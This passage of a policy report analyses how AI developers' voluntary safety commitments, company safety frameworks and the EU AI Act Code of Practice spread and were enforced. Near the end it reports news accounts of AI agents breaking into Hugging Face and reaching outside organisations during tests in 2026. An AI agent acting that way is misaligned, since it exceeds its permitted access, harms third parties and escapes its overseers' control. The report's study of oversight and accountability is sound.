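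One of those three points, for example, was for limiting access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it", as the companies had promised. To earn it, a company had to have published something showing that it restricts access to the weights specifically. Restrictions on data or code did not count. OpenAI earned the point by describing an internal service that controls which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not earn it, because its safety framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights. Cohere did not earn it either, because it had written only that it limits access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The scoring may not have been equally strict for every company, since Google and Microsoft both earned the point although the reasons recorded for them mention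 access controls in general and not weights.

### Disclosure and conduct

Anthropic did not get this point, but it may still have had strict controls to stop employees from copying its models, and either described them loosely or kept quiet about them to avoid helping thieves. The study measures what companies publish about their work, and critics can fairly object that the promises were mostly about what companies do.

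Wang and colleagues concede that a company could keep its promises without publishing any evidence. They respond that the promises were prominent and public, that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency, and that one of the commitments, public reporting, itself involved disclosure. The July text supports a slightly wider claim, because the companies also undertook to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures. Red-teaming and public reporting together supply 10 of the 30 indicators, and the objection that a company could comply without publishing evidence is much weaker for these.

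The most telling result is in public reporting, where all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons. Wang and colleagues observe that the market rewards companies for publicising capabilities. The gap also fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations are more exacting about work that outsiders can judge. The low average for the security of model weights, by contrast, is poor evidence of careless security, because no company had promised disclosure and there are good reasons for secrecy.

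Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited helpful steps even where a company's other conduct undermined those steps.

Two assessments disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, covered problems with the company's models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first promises, cites the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who found that the programme excluded them. Wang and colleagues found that it covered them and gave OpenAI both bounty points. The OpenAI page they cite dates from 2023, so a change in the programme after Stein-Perlman looked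 at it does not obviously explain the disagreement. The two assessments agree more closely on self-replication, the danger that a model might copy itself to other computers. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for it, and Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered every danger on the White House's list.

Some scores reflect how the indicators were designed more than what the companies disclosed or did. The companies had promised either to set up a new bounty or to include AI in an existing one, but the study awards a point for each. Google extended its existing programme, which the promise allowed, and so scored only 50%. If either option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%. Eight companies also received all four points for marking AI content, as many as Apple earned in total, because their main models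 did not produce sound or images.

### Early signatories and forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The July signers and the Forum members are almost the same companies, so these averages don't establish that early commitment or membership made companies more careful.

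| | Forum members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023 | 6 companies, average 74.4% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| Signed September 2023 | None | 8 companies, average 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024 | None | Apple, 13.3% |

Only Inflection signed early without joining the forum, and it scored below the September average. That is evidence against the idea that signing early led to higher scores, but one company is not enough to rule it out. No late signatory had joined the forum, so we also cannot tell how membership would have affected a late signatory's score.

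The forum may have helped its members by publishing technical reports meant partly to make voluntary commitments easier to carry out. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers counted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies and of belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Removing those two indicators, however, only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to about 30.

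Capability is probably more important. The six members were building some of the most powerful general-purpose models, so they had more dangers to test for and more reason to publish long reports on them. The September group included Adobe, whose main model makes images, and Palantir, which mostly builds software around other companies' models. The study scored the September companies against the July list of dangers, although the text they had signed required attention only to the relevant ones.

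Company size also mattered, but less consistently. Large companies had an advantage on social benefits, where Google and Microsoft scored 67% and Anthropic scored zero. But Apple, IBM and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic and scored much lower overall.

Selection makes the comparison harder still. The White House approached some companies before others, and the forum's founders chose to create it. Companies that already had safety teams may have been more likely both to sign in July and to join the forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' existing business practices suited the promises better. They doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both the July signatories and the later ones had more than 15 months before the scoring, except Apple, which had only about five. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before and after they joined the forum would be more informative,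 but the study scored companies only once. The White House promises created no yearly record like the emissions data that King and Lenox used.

### After the change of administration

The scores cover late 2024. Newer models have long since replaced the ones behind them, such as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The Biden administration, which obtained the promises, left office in January 2025. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

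The commitments did become less visible. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the watchdog group The Midas Project found Anthropic had deleted them from its transparency pages, apparently without notice. Separate pledges on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, 2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had since said the company still intended to honour its promises. If it does, this is decoupling in reverse, because the work continues after the policy has gone from the website. Outsiders would find it harder than before to check that work.

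It is also unclear when the commitments end, because the wording leaves open whether a European law or the law of a single US state would be enough to replace them.

### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? In part. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 and described their work in March 2023, four months before the promises. The study cannot show how many of the 256 points companies would already have earned in July 2023, because it has no earlier scores to compare. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making such promises, partly so that outsiders can see what changed. A rule was also in prospect, since the administration was working on an executive order and spoke openly of legislation.

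2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? The study includes only signatories, so it cannot answer this. Two possible comparisons are xAI and Mistral, which did not sign but joined a separate international pledge at Seoul in May 2024. Among the signatories, scores range from 13% to 83% under nearly the same promises, so a signature tells us little about what a company will disclose.

3. Whose wording did the others copy? The September signatories accepted most of the July text unchanged. That text came out of talks between the administration and the first seven companies, and nothing published with it shows who proposed which phrase. Even the promise to "establish or join a forum" could have come from either side, given that four of the companies founded one that same month.

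4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? Companies did best on the cheap promises. All 16 earned the point for joining a standards forum because they belonged to a large government-run consortium, while only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models. The indicators do not record whether a test ever delayed a release. Transformer, citing *The Washington Post*, relates that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. This is one insider's account, but it describes a company that tested its model, as promised, under a launch date that left little room for a bad result.

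5. What happens when the pressure ends? The scores stop 20 days before the change of administration, so they cannot show whether the practices lasted. Anthropic's deletion suggests that the public text lost some of its value to the company once the government that had asked for it was gone. Clark's assurance points the other way, but it cost Anthropic nothing to give.

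## How company safety frameworks spread, 2023 to 2025

In their promises to the White House, companies agreed to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. A safety framework fills that gap. Its core, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), is a commitment made in advance to take further precautions or stop once a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 there were twelve.

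### From a test to a release

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

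According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see how much it helped novices, how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. Testers have to try to draw out everything a model can do, because a determined attacker will do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, then receive the results and decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

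If it has, Anthropic must protect the model's weights better against theft and make the model harder to misuse. The misuse safeguards must make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources can consistently get help from the model that makes them much more dangerous than other tools would. Staff set out the evidence for the safeguards in a second report, and the chief executive and the officer decide whether to release the model. Before the release, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic has to reduce the risk in other ways until they are adequate. It may also have to pause the training of more capable models or, as a last resort, withdraw a model from use.

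In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone create a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), all three responded with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. They took these precautions without proof that the models were dangerous. But the precautions also allowed them to release the models, so the episode does not show whether any of them would have withheld a finished model.

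### The order of adoption

METR traces the idea of company safety frameworks to its own work in 2023, and Anthropic developed the first one with METR's help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Governments then set a deadline for other developers. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

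*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in the AGORA policy database, required each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Companies had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and set out what they would do if a model reached them. They also committed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all. As with the White House promises, companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments. Four more companies signed later.

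| Date | Company or event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| *21 May 2024* | *Sixteen companies sign in Seoul* |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft |
| February 2025 | xAI (draft; final version in August) |
| *10–11 February 2025* | *Paris summit and deadline* |
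| By March 2025 | NVIDIA |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories published a framework, as did two of the four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI from the original group, and 01.AI and MiniMax from the later one. Of the other two original signatories, IBM only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. NVIDIA was probably a few weeks late, because an earlier copy of METR's list included xAI's draft but still showed NVIDIA without a framework.

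Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully met the commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though both had published documents. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

### Judgement, imitation and the deadline

The companies probably chose to write the earliest frameworks themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before the Seoul summit. Both set thresholds at which they would have to stop development, which went well beyond what they had promised the White House. However, both companies expected some kind of regulation, and METR had encouraged Anthropic.

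This explanation is much weaker for the later frameworks. If each company had written one when its own models became dangerous enough, the adopters should have been the most capable developers. But Cohere and Naver published frameworks although neither was a leader in capability, and DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

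Imitation explains some of the frameworks' content. The Seoul text mentions no particular dangers, yet eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and ten cover cyberattacks. Companies could have taken both from the White House's list. But six frameworks also cover automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of other models, and neither government text mentions that. The six companies may have shared a technical worry, but that would explain shared phrases less easily. Anthropic and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, both write of seeking outside expertise for "capability and safeguards assessments", which suggests a common source.

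Advisers may have spread some of the content of safety frameworks from one company to another. METR publishes sample frameworks and offers to talk to companies considering one, and SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, helped G42 write its framework.

The government deadline best explains the timing. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. METR (2025) counted twelve in March, and its December edition covers the same twelve, so at most five companies can have had one when the year began. At least seven therefore published within about three months, around the Paris summit, and none joined them in the following nine. Anthropic's policy had been available to copy for well over a year by then. Some companies may have been preparing for the European Union's draft code of practice, which also asked for a framework,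 but that would not explain why adoption stopped in March.

### A common outline with different thresholds

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven describe security for model weights. Fewer make commitments that could delay a product. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

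Companies that agree on a danger may still set the threshold in different places, as the definitions for chemical and biological weapons illustrate.

| Company and level | Whom the model would have to help | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly", in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
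| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | Someone of medium skill, or an expert working on a new weapon | "Meaningful uplift" |
| Meta, critical | Small groups of low or moderate skill, in one of its scenarios | The model would "uniquely enable" the scenario |

A new model that gives novices the same dangerous help as a competitor's existing model could reach OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's critical threshold. OpenAI compares the new model with what was available in 2021, before either model existed, while Meta requires the help to be unique. Pistillo reports the complaint that such differences make it hard to compare companies, and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of the simpler abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous.

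The largest developers also came to allow themselves a similar exception, which lets them consider what competitors are doing when they judge their own safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such a clause, and Google DeepMind added a similar one in September 2025. This resembles a repeated game in which every company complies until one is seen to stop. The clause protects a careful company from losing business to a careless one when its caution would bring no benefit, but one company's lapse can then lower the standard for the rest.

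### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at SaferAI, scored the written commitments of all twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

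On testing frequency, for instance, Anthropic scored 100% because it ties its tests both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less. One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores.

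| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion | 54% | 75% |

A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each of the 65 criteria favours the scorers' more generous judgements. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that companies copied the outline of a framework much more readily than its most demanding commitments.

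The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy the risk committees and auditors used by banks or nuclear operators. In risk analysis, combining the best score on each criterion gives only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require. No company states what probability of a catastrophe of a given size it would consider unacceptable. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown types of risk, and none scored more than 10%, although an early version of OpenAI's framework had set up a team effort to do this.

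Microsoft and Amazon scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI, despite their long experience of corporate governance. They may have procedures that they left out of their frameworks, and such omissions can lower a score. Google DeepMind lost points for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", though this change may not have affected who makes the decisions.

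Companies outside the five that the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Amazon describes its security in the most detail, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to make for companies under less pressure to carry them out. A company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous capability when its models are nowhere near it. G42's third place calls for particular caution because the organisation that scored its framework had helped to write it.

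The criteria are deliberately aspirational, so 34% is not equivalent to a failing grade. They also reward explicit wording. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on these criteria, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers conduct beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### What frameworks leave to chance

Each framework mainly governs what one company does with its own models. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the frameworks leave developers unprepared for failures that involve several organisations or kinds of danger at once. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers without being able to improve itself, or a cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers for such cases, no shared response plans and no permanent forum where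 companies and governments would coordinate. By contrast, nuclear regulators have a common scale for describing incidents, and international health rules require countries to report signs of an outbreak within a set time.

As in the cost model above, the explanation is that everyone shares the benefit of one company's preparations. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for given scenarios, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Better plans might earn a company access to public computing power or government contracts.

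This argument relies on analogy, and no trial of the registry supports it. Mengesha also expects companies to resist rules that limit their discretion. The gap is smaller for warnings than for joint action. Anthropic and G42 scored 90% in the SaferAI study for promising to share information with governments and other companies.

### Similar wording and similar conduct

xAI undertook in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. There had been a similar problem with an earlier promise. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but by April 2024 three had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

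Two companies can both promise to make a risk "acceptable" and intend to follow their frameworks, yet reach different decisions because they mean different things by the word. OpenAI's leaders may accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and may decide without its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the evidence.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their biological thresholds differently, yet they added similar protections in 2025, around when their models became capable enough to cause concern. A shared technical problem explains this better than imitation does. A reader could not have predicted it from the framework texts alone, and neither the texts nor scores based on them can replace outside checks. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promises a review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. None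 of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? For the first companies, yes. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks before the Seoul commitments and long before European and Californian law made frameworks compulsory. Most of the others waited until governments had asked for one and the deadline was close.

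2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? All twelve frameworks come from Seoul signatories, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, published none (seventeen Chinese developers made a separate pledge in 2024). Companies that already planned a framework had little reason not to sign, however, which exaggerates the effect of signing. And eight of the twenty signatories never produced the kind of framework they had promised.

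3. Whose wording did the others copy? The Seoul text repeats the eight White House promises in the same order, as "current best practices". Its main requirements of thresholds, safeguards and a readiness to stop match the design that METR proposed and Anthropic adopted eight months earlier. The governments thus spread a norm that a company and an evaluator had devised, and gave other companies a date by which to adopt it.

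4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? It held at a moderate cost in 2025, when three developers paid for extra protection against biological misuse. The record at xAI is worse. Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the company's draft framework, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them. On the commitment to halt development if safeguards prove inadequate, which could cost a company most, no framework scored above 50%.

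5. What happens when the pressure ends? NVIDIA apparently published its framework a few weeks after the Paris deadline, but no other company followed in 2025, and the commitments set no penalty for those that never published. Companies that already had frameworks kept them, though some later loosened the terms. European and Californian rules soon took the place of the summit deadline, so there was never a period long enough to show whether the frameworks would have survived without outside pressure.

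## The European Union's Code of Practice

A company that ignored the Seoul commitments risked little more than a poor rating from a watchdog. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a developer that neglects similar precautions can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

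### From the law to a company's procedures

The relevant duties apply to companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots, coding tools and many other products. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. The Act adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attack and theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

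The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to work that out, and on 10 July 2025 it published the result as a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which takes less paperwork than other routes. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, must show compliance by other means. Signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

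The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

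### The safety and security chapter

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern every general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial edition of the full text. Zacherl, a vice-chair of the drafting, and his colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

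A signatory that wants to release a new model needs a safety framework. The company's management must approve the framework at least two weeks before the release, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy. For each main danger, the framework divides models into tiers according to what they can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the new model's capabilities. The company must justify the tiers and estimate when a future model will reach the next one.

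The company must then consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for others. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin, in case tests missed something or safeguards fail. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

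A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The most capable models generally need a new report every six months.

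Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

The public sees much less of signatories' frameworks and reports than the AI Office does. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

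### Which measures came from the companies

The Code's tiers are recognisably the companies' invention, since they work like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's first framework. The Code keeps this design and lets each company set its own tiers, so two signatories can still set them differently. It adds the safety margin, the forecasts and the duty to justify each tier to a regulator.

A second measure requires signatories to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, for example by giving it tools or more computing time. Anthropic's policy already required this before the Code appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's rule with the published reports of eight developers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible output limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some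 weapons-related tests. But several of the company frameworks lacked such a commitment, so the Code turned what some developers already did into an expectation for all signatories.

The drafters also adopted outside testing, which OpenAI had already used for GPT-4, and expanded it. The Code requires independent evaluators to assess a model before release unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). After release, the company must give evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. None of the twelve company frameworks had offered evaluators that freedom to publish.

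The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator may prove important. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, acknowledged a month after the Code appeared that few organisations could do such work rigorously and securely. It also reported that its members often differed in what they wanted from outside assessments.

The incident deadlines, by contrast, appear to come mainly from the Act itself. The limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those that Article 73 sets for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The drafters seem to have added the five-day limit for cyber breaches.

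So the law followed the companies on the design of a safety framework and went beyond them on outside access and reporting. The glossary keeps the law tied to company practice by defining "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. A developer that improves its tests can therefore raise the standard for its competitors. But if the leading developers all relaxed a practice, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that it was still accepted as best.

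### Full signatories, xAI and Meta

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (1 August 2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list, which it still updates, has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies with no model that the safety chapter would cover.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It had released Grok 4 without a model card a few weeks earlier, so its choice did not reflect a strong record on safety disclosure. One possible reason is that the copyright chapter threatened its supply of training material, whereas the safety chapter let it define its own thresholds.

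Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act and find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

Meta's published policy was not obviously weaker than the signatories' policies. In the SaferAI scores reported above, its framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. Of the twelve companies in that study, the six full signatories averaged 22% and the five that signed nothing averaged 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole difference, since the other four signatories also averaged 16%. Meta did much worse on AI Lab Watch's broader scorecard, but the attitudes that lowered its score there may also explain why it refused to sign.

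Mistral agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework and missed the deadline. It then signed the Code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk. Mistral could have one without outsiders knowing, because companies send the full text to the AI Office and publish at most a summary.

### Effects outside Europe

A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so tests done for the EU also cover the model that Americans use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the safety chapter might shape expectations for developers worldwide. METR (2025) has already written a template framework to fit the Code and put it in the public domain for any company to use. It had earlier written one to fit the Code's third draft.

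A company can adapt a template for European officials without changing its tests. Access to models gives some evidence of what happens in practice, and in early 2026 it matched governments' legal authority rather poorly. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but still had no access. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, despite having no comparable law to enforce. At that stage, a government's technical expertise and relationship with the company seem to have mattered more than its legal authority, although the Commission's enforcement powers were still three months away.

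### Standards bodies and the Oxford comparison

The Code is partly a temporary substitute for formal standards. Companies can use it until European standards come into effect, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write those standards, often by adapting ones from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following a recognised European standard protects a company more than following the Code does, because it gives the company a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise.

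Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The interviewees respected the international standards bodies' procedures but reported that few companies adopted the bodies' AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance. They also doubted that the bodies could keep up with the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards should cover well-established problems and that faster organisations should handle newer technical questions. Their case study was bias in language models. Keeping up is probably harder for catastrophic risk, which is a less mature subject.

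*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford research memo, compares international standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standards include ISO 31000, on managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. Both kinds of document assign responsibility and provide for assessing risks, deciding which need action and making later revisions. The frameworks name particular dangers and tests but seldom explain why a threshold was chosen or how a test score translates into a probability of harm. The standards explain how to reason about risk but were not written with the most advanced models in mind.

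The table sets the Code beside both.

| Step | Company frameworks | Risk-management standards | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Mostly a fixed list | A procedure without a list | Four fixed risks and a search for others |
| Setting limits | Capability thresholds, seldom justified | Likelihood and severity | Capability tiers, with a justification and an estimate of both |
| Analysing risks | Mainly model tests, sometimes with triggers for deeper ones | Several methods together | Model tests, other information and risk modelling |
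| Testing by outsiders | Varies by company | Rarely mentioned | Compulsory, with exceptions |
| Reporting accidents | Some internal or external channels | Absent from the general standards | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

The Code's drafters thus combined the companies' thresholds with the standards' sequence of steps. They did not adopt the numerical limits that some industries use, such as aviation's ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The memo's lead author, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair of the Code, so the memo's support for combining the two traditions is not an independent endorsement of the result.

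### Enforcement to December 2026

The AI Office began its first month of enforcement with 38 additional staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Code's chairs had called for a safety unit of 100 people and warned that ordinary government pay and recruitment would not attract enough experts.

On 29 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked leading developers about security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training material. The requests are binding, and the Office can fine a company for a false or misleading answer. If the answers fall short, the Office can test the model itself.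 etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure facilities for this testing.

The requests followed serious accidents. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she added that companies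 sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. This exposes a weakness in the reporting deadlines, because they may never start to run for a company that monitors its models badly.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts some research, and the agents escaped during testing. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people as saying that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said it could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or taken a model off the market. Managers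 weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected penalty therefore know the maximum fine but can only guess how likely they are to pay it.

### Capture and burden

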